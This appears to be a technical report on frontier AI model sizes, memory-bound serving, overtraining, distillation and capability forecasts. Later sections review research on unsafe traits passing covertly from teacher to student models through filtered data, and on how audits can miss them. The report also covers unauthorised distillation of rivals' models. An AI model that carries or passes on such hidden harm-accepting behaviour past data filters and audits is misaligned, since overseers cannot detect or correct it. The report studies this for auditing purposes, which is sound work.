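Chinese developers have also built larger models, despite having little access to NVIDIA's racks. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, lists Alibaba, Xiaomi and DeepSeek among the developers whose models have passed a trillion parameters since September 2025. Quantisation made this much easier, because storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 lets the same hardware hold a model four times as large. The weights of Kimi K2's 4-bit successors nearly fill the memory of an eight-H100 server, and Kimi K3's take up about 70% of the memory of an eight-B300 server. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, may have chosen those sizes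 to fit these servers, though it hasn't said so.

Together, these cases make memory a likely reason companies with many users and small domains avoided multi-trillion-parameter models in 2024 and 2025, but they don't show that it was the main reason. Training budgets, disappointing results from GPT-4.5 and cheap gains from reasoning would have limited model sizes to some extent on any hardware.

### Erdil's forecasts

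In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025. Grok 4 is larger than GPT-4 by Musk's figure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably is by Li's estimate. GPT-5 is less clear, because Li's central estimate is only slightly above the 1.8 trillion parameters reported for GPT-4. OpenAI also charged the same $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o, so Erdil's own method would give little reason to think GPT-5 was larger than GPT-4o. The two Claude Opus 4 models refused so many of Li's questions that we can't tell from their scores whether they were larger than GPT-4. Erdil's forecast was more likely right than wrong, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

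By 2026 there is stronger evidence that frontier models have grown larger than GPT-4. Kimi K3 is about one and a half times GPT-4's rumoured size of 1.8 trillion parameters. Li's central estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are two to three times GPT-4's size, although the ranges for both extend below 1.8 trillion.

Erdil also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation's release, a period that ends in mid-2028 if counted from mid-2025. A model ten times GPT-5's estimated size would have about 20 trillion parameters, and one ten times Grok 4's would have about 30 trillion. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion. The largest models Musk has announced are versions of Grok 5 with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, according to MindStudio. *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026) reported in August that the model was still unreleased and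 due by the end of the year.

So far, growth is well below the pace needed for a tenfold increase. Serving hardware is unlikely to keep growth this slow, since the limit for Rubin racks at 80 tokens per second is about 83 trillion parameters. Erdil expected customers' budgets to matter more. He guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more time to reason, would be a better buy than models with 100 trillion. The central estimates for the leading models of 2026 all fall within the 1 to 10 trillion range.

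## Why train a small model on more text than is compute-optimal?

Training a small model on more text can recover some of the quality it loses by being small. The developer pays for the extra training once, while the smaller model saves memory and arithmetic on every token it serves. Engineers call this overtraining, although the model keeps improving, just less than a larger model would have with the same training compute.

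### The ratio of text to parameters

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on less text. The team found that N and D should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

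To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much compute as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

The published formula didn't match the published rule. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a chart and found that the original coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their own fit gives about 20:

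loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Later estimates of the compute-optimal ratio are higher. Meta's, for example, is 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, and the calculation earlier in this report assumes 120 per active parameter at 8x sparsity and 240 at 30x.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) supports the direction of that change. It found that, with training compute fixed, sparser models do best with more total parameters but fewer active ones, which leaves compute for more text. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) found the same pattern in another team's experiments, at every budget tested. The exact multiples are less certain, because the main example in *Parameters vs FLOPs* uses 10²⁰ operations, about a ten-millionth of a leading company's budget in 2026.

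### Adding the cost of serving

As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the 20-token rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. It ignores what the model costs to use. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add that cost. If S is the number of tokens the model will read and write for users over its lifetime, then

total operations = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

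They hold the loss fixed and find the N and D that minimize this total. The equation has no general algebraic solution, so they solve it numerically.

Suppose a company wants a model as good as Chinchilla and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients, the best choice is a model half the size, trained on 2.7 times as much text:

- 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens: loss = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739
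- 34.5 billion parameters, 3.75 trillion tokens: loss = 1.8172 + 0.1042 + 0.0525 = 1.9739
- Operations for the larger model: 5.9 × 10²³ (training) + 14.0 × 10²³ (serving) = 19.9 × 10²³
- Operations for the smaller model: 7.8 × 10²³ (training) + 6.9 × 10²³ (serving) = 14.7 × 10²³

The smaller model takes 26% fewer operations in total, and its weights need half the memory. The best choice depends heavily on expected demand:

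| Tokens served | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations saved, compared with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 58 billion | 1.7 trillion | 30 | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 34.5 billion | 3.75 trillion | 109 | 26% |
| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 13 trillion | 620 | 60% |

The last row applies the formula well outside the range of data it was fitted to. To test such ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling. But formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra text would help. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of large runs less accurately the further it extrapolates. The real saving for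 a heavily used model is therefore probably smaller than 60%.

Counting operations has the opposite bias, because it treats an operation in decode as no more expensive than one in training. Sardana and colleagues also estimate costs in dollars, assuming that chips use 50% of their arithmetic capacity in training but 1% when generating text. For a model that matches the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model and serves 2 trillion tokens, ignoring inference wastes only 1.3% of the operations but adds 36% to the cost.

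One percent is too pessimistic for a service with large batches. Erdil's figure for a typical setup was 17%, which would make each decode operation cost about three times as much as a training operation. At that ratio, if all 10 trillion tokens in the example were output, the best model would have about 27 billion parameters and be trained on 6.5 trillion tokens.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to serving cost. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (Bian, Yan and Venkataraman, 2025) found that models of the same size can differ in latency by up to 3.5 times, depending on their architecture.

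### Saving arithmetic and saving memory

For a mixture-of-experts model, the N in the formula for operations is the number of active parameters. A company therefore has reason to reduce active parameters to lower the cost of arithmetic, and to reduce total parameters to stay within memory limits.

A company that faces only a memory limit doesn't have to overtrain. It can make the model denser instead. Suppose it has 2 × 10²⁶ operations for training, the earlier figure for a leading company in 2024, and can serve at most 1.3 trillion total parameters, the limit for H100 servers. It could spend the whole budget in any of these ways:

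| Sparsity | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Operations per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1.3 trillion | 26 trillion | 20 | 2.6 trillion |
| 2 | 650 billion | 51 trillion | 79 | 1.3 trillion |
| 4 | 325 billion | 103 trillion | 316 | 0.65 trillion |
| 8 | 163 billion | 205 trillion | 1,260 | 0.33 trillion |

All four models take up the same memory. The dense one has too little text to reach Meta's recommended ratio of 40, while the sparsest has about ten times as much as it needs to reach the 120 assumed for its sparsity. A model somewhere between the first two rows would fit in memory with no overtraining. Abnar and colleagues found the same tendency in small models, where the best sparsity for a fixed number of total parameters fell as training compute rose.

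The dense model would need eight times as much arithmetic per token as the sparsest, so a company with many users would prefer the sparser models in the lower rows. Limited memory keeps the total number of parameters small, and the cost of arithmetic then favours few active parameters and long training. If the company has enough text, the result is a small, heavily overtrained model.

Reducing active parameters may also hurt performance in ways that the loss doesn't reflect. Abnar and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss, the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension. They suspect that these models do too little computation per token for such tasks, and suggest that reasoning step by step could make up for it.

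### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is another reason to keep a model small. The model often generates several attempts at each problem, so part of training becomes a large inference job.

A developer whose model reasons at length pays mostly for cache reads, as in the earlier example of DeepSeek-R1 on a 72-GPU rack. R1's weights take up only 2% of the rack's memory, so shrinking the model would make room for few extra attempts. The weights take up more than half the memory of eight H100s, so a smaller model would leave much more room there. Developers who relied on small servers therefore had a stronger reason to keep total parameters down.

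Speed matters too, even though no user is waiting, because the model must finish an attempt before the developer can grade it and train the model on it. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 21 minutes at 80 tokens per second. It takes more than two hours at 13 tokens per second, the limit given earlier for a model with 4.2 trillion parameters on H100 servers. A thousand rounds, one after another, would take about two weeks at the faster speed and three months at the slower one. Developers can overlap the rounds to save time, but then the model learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

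Small models can also be the better choice when a model can make several attempts at each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed amount of arithmetic per question, which a small model can use to make more attempts. It counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct. Across 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters, the best choice was much smaller and more overtrained than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This result applies directly to tasks like programming, where software can often test each answer, but less well to tasks where nobody can tell which attempt is right.

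### Are frontier models 100 times past the optimum?

In the lecture for Patel's podcast, Pope uses a simple rule to estimate how far companies overtrain. When one part of a total cost rises as another falls, the total is often lowest where the two are about equal. Pope therefore assumes that companies spend equal amounts on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving.

A served token takes a third as many operations as a pretraining token, but chips work less efficiently in decode, so Pope treats the two as costing about the same. The number of training tokens should then roughly equal the number of tokens served. Pope's estimate continues as follows:

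1. A single model serves perhaps 50 million tokens per second for two months before a successor replaces it, which makes about 200 trillion tokens.
2. Pretraining should therefore also use about 200 trillion tokens.
3. A frontier model might have 100 billion active parameters, for which the Chinchilla rule recommends 2 trillion tokens.
4. The model is overtrained by a factor of 200 / 2 = 100.

Pope stressed that the estimate has large error bars. Patel had heard a figure of 150 trillion training tokens, which would fit the estimate, but said it was not well sourced.

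The calculation used in forecasts of model size assumes instead that the largest models of 2026 are compute-optimal:

| | Pope | Forecast calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Training tokens | about 200 trillion | about 160 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 2,000 | 120 |
| Pretraining operations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

The two estimates assume similar amounts of text but differ about thirteenfold in active parameters. Pope's rule can't show which parameter count is right, because active parameters cancel out of it. By the same rule, a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters that served 200 trillion tokens should also train on about 200 trillion, only a quarter more than the forecast calculation assumes.

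The factor of 100 also depends on the old ratio for dense models. Pope's model is overtrained by a factor of about 17 if the optimal ratio is 120 tokens per active parameter, or about 8 if the ratio is 240. The equal-cost rule is also only approximate. In the worked example above, training and serving took similar amounts of arithmetic when the model served 10 trillion tokens, but serving took two and a half times as much as training when it served 100 trillion. If reinforcement learning and serving each use as much compute as training on 200 trillion tokens, Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives about 113 trillion training tokens for a model with 100 billion parameters, or 57 times the Chinchilla amount.

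Developers have published token counts for some open models. The figures below for Llama 3.1 405B and the last two models come from the developers' technical reports. The other Llama figures and the Gemma figures come from Sardana et al. and Roberts et al.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 14 |
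| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 857 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 24 |

Gemma 7B was trained on 857 tokens per parameter, about 43 times the recommended 20. Roberts and colleagues mistakenly describe it as 857 times past the recommended ratio.

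Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, at nearly 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. Two larger open models stayed far below 100 times their own compute-optimal ratios. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about the same amount of text as the 8B, which it estimated was close to optimal for the larger model. Kimi K2 was trained on about twice the 240 tokens per active parameter assumed to be optimal for its sparsity.

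These models are from 2023 to 2025, and the leading American companies don't publish the figures needed to answer the question for theirs. Li's central estimate of 4.7 trillion total parameters for GPT-5.5 would mean about 590 billion active parameters at 8x sparsity or 160 billion at 30x, both of which are between the two assumptions. Companies with many users have good reason to overtrain, so exact compute-optimality is unlikely. But Pope's figures imply less pretraining compute than a leading company could afford in 2024. A company with ten times as much compute and no more text would have to repeat its text or use more active parameters. Pope also cautions that a company can't be sure a model will be good enough to attract users, and if it isn't, the extra training is wasted.

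### What overtraining costs

Rounding the weights may harm an overtrained model more. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) fitted formulas to more than 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters trained on up to 26 billion tokens. When the weights were rounded after training, the damage grew with the amount of training text and shrank with the number of parameters. Past a certain point, more text made the rounded model worse. One possible reason is that longer training makes the model rely on finer details of each weight.

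This could cancel the memory saving. In the worked example, the 34.5-billion-parameter model takes up 34.5 GB at eight bits per weight, and the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB at four. If only the larger one works well at four bits, the company has saved arithmetic but almost no memory. But the finding about extra text applies to rounding after training, and developers can use quantisation-aware training instead, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3. Kumar and colleagues also tested models far smaller than frontier ones.

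Extra pretraining can also make fine-tuning less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any later change. Both versions were trained on roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter or more, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on a few hundred.

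Roberts and colleagues tested whether this problem removes the advantage of small models. Fine-tuning moved the best choice back towards larger models, but it was still smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the best overtrained model solved 56.1% after fine-tuning, against 29.0% for the best compute-optimal one. But the overtrained model had 149 million parameters and the other had 901 million, so the same amount of arithmetic allowed about seven attempts by the smaller model and one by the larger. The result shows that overtraining can still help when several attempts are useful, but not that an overtrained model is as good as a compute-optimal one on a single attempt.

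The supply of text sets another limit. The forecast calculation assumes that a company can collect at most 200 trillion different tokens, about half of them text and the rest from other media. Training on the amount Pope estimates would use all of them, as would training the sparsest model in the table of ways to spend the 2024 budget.

A developer who runs out of new text can repeat the old text, with diminishing returns. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes an earlier formula in which the first repeat is worth almost as much as new text and each later one adds less, up to a ceiling. According to *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), this formula is too optimistic because too many repeats make a model memorise its training text and do worse on new text.

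A shortage of text therefore limits overtraining. As training budgets grow and the supply of new text doesn't, developers have to spend more of their compute on active parameters, even if that makes their models more expensive to serve.

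## When does it pay to train a large model to teach a smaller one?

A developer who runs short of training text can get more out of each token by training the small model with help from a larger one. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student. They use the same names when the two models are the same size or the teacher is smaller.

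### Three ways to teach a model

In ordinary pretraining, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the text supplies one right answer. In the oldest form of distillation, a teacher reads the same text and supplies its own probabilities, which the student learns to match. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use a loss for each token that, apart from a small term for stability, amounts to:

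loss = −(1 − λ) log q(actual token) − λ Σ p(a) log q(a)

Here p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, and λ is the teacher's weight, from 0 (ordinary training) to 1.

Suppose the text reads "She ordered a cup of coffee", and only three tokens could follow "cup of":

| Next token | Teacher | Student | log(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
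| tea | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.41 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.41 |
| soup | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.39 |

With λ = 0, the loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61, and training raises "coffee" and lowers both "tea" and "soup". With λ = 1, the loss is −(0.6 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.4) = 1.12, and training raises "tea" and "coffee" and lowers "soup" until the loss reaches its minimum of 0.90. The student then learns from one sentence roughly how likely each word is, which it would otherwise have to work out from many sentences.

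Developers can also have the teacher write answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. This requires no access to the teacher's probabilities. But the student trains only on the teacher's answers, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score each token. The last column of the table shows this score, and training on it would make a student that wrote "soup" less likely to write it again. Developers of frontier models widely use this method after pretraining, according to *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026).

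The teacher needs fast memory mainly when it generates text. When it only reads existing text or scores a student's attempt, it can process many tokens at once, as in prefill, and its speed is limited by how fast the hardware does arithmetic. A model too large to answer users quickly can therefore still work efficiently as a teacher.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing all of the teacher's probabilities for 15 trillion tokens of text would take 3.8 million terabytes. Developers can instead store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, or run the teacher while the student trains.

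### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they distilled six teachers into students of many sizes. In another, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training text. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%.

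*Distillation Scaling Laws* reports that distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of text or compute, after which ordinary training catches up. That amount is higher for larger students. If a developer has to train a teacher for the sake of one student, spending the same compute on training the student directly always gives a better result. Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as teaching several students.

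A better teacher can also produce a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for the student to reproduce, and eventually the student stops benefiting. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends on more than their size. They conclude that a teacher's size and training text affect the student only through the loss the teacher reaches.

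Lu and Liu (2026) provide a partial check in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*. They trained 24 teachers and used each to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens, combining ordinary training with training on the teacher's probabilities. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and lower is better. The last three columns give the student's improvement over ordinary training.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | Perplexity on similar text | Perplexity on other text | Benchmark accuracy |
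|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30 billion | 10.0 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 50 billion | 10.3 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | 6.8 | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

The first three teachers differ greatly in size but predict text about equally well, and they helped the student about equally on text like the training data. This supports Busbridge and colleagues. The gains differed more on other kinds of text, so a teacher's loss doesn't determine everything the student learns. The last teacher was the best of all 24, yet it improved the student's benchmark accuracy less than the other three did, though benchmark results for models this small are noisy.

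Bao and colleagues found a similar limit for on-policy distillation. They tested 25 teacher-student pairs of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The teachers had been trained with reinforcement learning. The largest student peaked at 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest. The smallest student peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, its best result, but at 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter one.

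Whenever the student was larger than its teacher, it ended up outperforming the teacher. A developer could therefore run reinforcement learning on a small model, which generates text quickly, and transfer the gains to a large one. The experiments covered only one family of models and one subject, but they weaken the case for running reinforcement learning on a very large teacher.

### Why a company might train a teacher it can't serve widely

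Training a huge model just to teach one small one could still be worthwhile for a developer whose serving hardware limits the student's size and who has already used the available text. The finding about single students assumes that the developer could instead spend the same compute on training the student for longer. This developer can't usefully do that, so a teacher is one of the few ways left to turn extra compute into a better small model. Whether this works at frontier scale is uncertain, because Busbridge and colleagues' largest training runs used about a thirtieth as much text as recent open models.

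The teacher's slowness matters much less than it would in a public service, because a developer assembling training data can run many conversations at once. Suppose the teacher writes a million answers of 5,000 tokens each. At 7 tokens per second, the speed estimated earlier for a model with 7.3 trillion parameters on H100 servers, each answer would take 12 minutes, which is longer than most users would wait. The whole set would cost $750,000 at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.5. By Pope's estimate, a popular model serves 200 trillion tokens in its lifetime, 40,000 times as many as the 5 billion in this set.

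The best-documented case of a large teacher is Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that it has 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total. Meta was still training Behemoth when it released two smaller models, Maverick and Scout, and credited their quality to distillation from it. Both smaller models have 17 billion active parameters. Maverick has 400 billion in total and fits in one eight-H100 server, and Scout has 109 billion and fits on a single H100 at four bits. At eight bits, Behemoth's weights alone would need more than three eight-H100 servers.

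If Behemoth and Maverick each processed 30 trillion tokens, the arithmetic would be:

- Training Maverick: 6 × 17 billion × 30 trillion = 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- Computing Behemoth's probabilities for the same text: 2 × 288 billion × 30 trillion = 1.7 × 10²⁵
- Training Behemoth: 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion = 5.2 × 10²⁵

Running Behemoth separately to supply the probabilities would have taken more than five times as much compute as training Maverick. Meta avoided most of this extra compute by distilling Maverick while Behemoth was still in pretraining. Behemoth had to predict each token for its own training anyway, so Meta could use the same predictions to teach Maverick. It ran Behemoth separately only for text it had added to Maverick's training data. Meta reports "substantial quality improvements" from the method but gives no figures for a Maverick trained without it.

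Google has also used distillation in pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues list its Gemma and Gemini families and Apple's models among those for which distillation worked better than ordinary pretraining. They also cite a 2024 study that found the opposite.

The evidence is weaker for most other closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but doesn't name any. Erdil infers from the price, speed and quality of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they were probably distilled.

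### What else the student learns

A student model can pick up traits its developer never meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class and the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

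Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must start from the same base model. Later experiments have also found transfer between different base models, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as weak. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) suggests one reason the starting point might matter. Distillation moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and models with similar weights may share behaviour that never appears in the training text.

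The strength of the effect depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights and needs fewer computing resources. It also usually faded when the student's instructions at test time differed from those used in training.

Feng and colleagues confirmed part of this. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest add-on named it 87% of the time. But they found that full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, given far more data. Developers distill on much larger datasets, so finding no effect in small experiments is little reassurance. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits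 More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a measure of the hidden trait rose from 2.0 to 8.5 as the number of examples grew from 10,000 to 60,000.

A large teacher and a small student have different numbers of parameters, so they can't start from identical weights. A pair like Behemoth and Maverick therefore doesn't meet Cloud and colleagues' condition. A student made by removing parameters from the teacher could meet it in part.

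In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary distillation. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people when this helped it reach a goal, and another to avoid them. They had both versions answer the same science and reasoning questions, kept only the correct answers, and trained smaller models with different bases on them. In test scenarios that set a business goal against human safety, a Qwen2.5-7B student chose the safer option 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. For a Granite student, the figures were 52% and 28%.

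The difference persisted when another model paraphrased the answers before training. Further training on human preferences made the students more cautious, but those taught by the harm-accepting model still chose the safer option less often than those taught by the original Qwen3-32B. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and one student showed almost none. Tang and Yen built their teachers to differ sharply, so their figures show how much distillation can transfer but not how much it usually transfers.

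Desirable traits don't reliably transfer either. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods of making teachers rely less on misleading patterns in their data. After ordinary distillation, students often relied on those patterns more than their teachers did.

Distillation can also help remove dangerous abilities. Unlearning is training meant to remove an ability, but it usually only suppresses the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. When they distilled this model into a new one with random weights, the student learned English but was much slower than its teacher to relearn Korean.

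Another of their experiments shows why the starting weights matter. They took a model that could process Korean and trained it to imitate one that had never been trained on Korean, until the two gave nearly the same outputs. The imitator still relearned Korean quickly because the ability had remained in its old weights, while a randomly initialised student of the same teacher did not learn it quickly. This fits subliminal learning, where hidden traits are more likely to pass from teacher to student if both started from the same weights.

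To save compute, Lee and colleagues then tried partly randomising the old weights before distilling. At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of retraining from scratch on filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the compute. Results were less impressive for Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from which they tried to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber weapons. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team suspects it used too little text for distillation.

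### Auditing a model whose teacher is secret

These experiments suggest that an auditor can't judge a distilled model from its training data alone. Tang and Yen's examples were correct answers to harmless questions. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* adds that even when every example passes a filter, the dataset as a whole can still carry a signal, such as which prompts remain after filtering.

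Testing the student directly is more informative, but the auditor has to choose the right tests. Tang and Yen's two kinds of student differed clearly in how they weighed goals against harm, but showed no consistent difference on two standard tests of refusing harmful requests. An auditor who ran only the refusal tests would have missed the difference in how they weighed harm. Access to the teacher would help, because any unusual behaviour in it would suggest what to test for in the student. If the company won't give access, it could at least share its own test results.

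The auditor also needs to know which version of the teacher the company used. Behemoth taught Maverick during pretraining, before Meta had trained Behemoth to follow instructions or refuse requests. A safety report on the finished Behemoth would have described a model that behaved differently from the one that taught Maverick. The student's starting weights matter too, because a student that began as a copy of the teacher is more likely to have the teacher's hidden abilities than one that began with random weights.

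Laws or company policies that require safety tests only before public release would not cover a teacher model used solely inside the company, even though it could influence models that millions of people use.

### Distillation without permission

A company can also distill a rival's model by sending it questions through a public interface and training its own model on the answers. The company doesn't need enough memory to hold the teacher, because the teacher runs on the rival's chips. This makes the method especially attractive to companies with little access to large scale-up domains.

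In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which could look like ordinary use over several months.

In September, a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader allegations, naming the same three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, often through resellers that hid who was asking, and that the Chinese government probably knew. Anthropic published new figures the same month, attributing 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba operation aimed at Claude's reasoning, according to ClawBeat's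 *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report by The Hacker News.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The published volumes neither prove nor disprove this. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report would come to 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but later stages of training need much less data. Tang and Yen changed their student models' behaviour with answers to fewer than 17,000 questions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

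Anthropic also warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The research on inherited traits partly supports this, since refusals and bias corrections transferred unreliably. But a company that distills a rival's model can add its own safety training, so distillation alone doesn't determine how safe the result is.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Martindale also expects direct extraction to be easier to stop than the purchase of other people's conversations with a model, which requires no contact with the company that runs the model.

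## What do memory limits imply for forecasts of AI capability?

Chip makers announce the memory and bandwidth of new racks years before the racks reach data centres in quantity, so forecasters can use these announcements to estimate how large a model companies will be able to serve. The forecast calculation from earlier sections does this for each year to 2031, and projects models with about 10 trillion total parameters in 2026, 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031. News from 2026 casts doubt on some of the inputs, and a model's size is only a rough guide to its ability.

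### The projection year by year

The calculation begins with electric power, which determines how many chips a company can run. It assumes that a leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) of its own computing capacity at the end of 2025 and will have 10 GW at the end of 2027 and 40 GW at the end of 2030. It also assumes that the company uses roughly a quarter to a third of that power to pretrain its largest model for three months, at 40% of the chips' rated 8-bit speed.

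The company also has at most 200 trillion different tokens of training data. If the compute-optimal model needs more, the calculation splits the shortfall equally between repeating the data and adding active parameters. For 2028, it goes as follows:

1. Three gigawatts of GPUs from the GB200 generation perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in three months.
2. At 30x sparsity and 240 tokens per active parameter, training takes 6 × 240 × (active parameters)² operations. The compute-optimal model therefore has 3.7 trillion active parameters and needs 900 trillion tokens.
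3. That is about 4.5 times the available data. The square root of 4.5 is 2.1, so the company trains a model with 2.1 times as many active parameters, or 7.9 trillion, and goes through the data 2.1 times.
4. At 30x sparsity, the model has about 240 trillion total parameters.

As before, the limits in the last column are for 4-bit weights and 80 tokens per second. They also assume that racks are in wide use a year after release.

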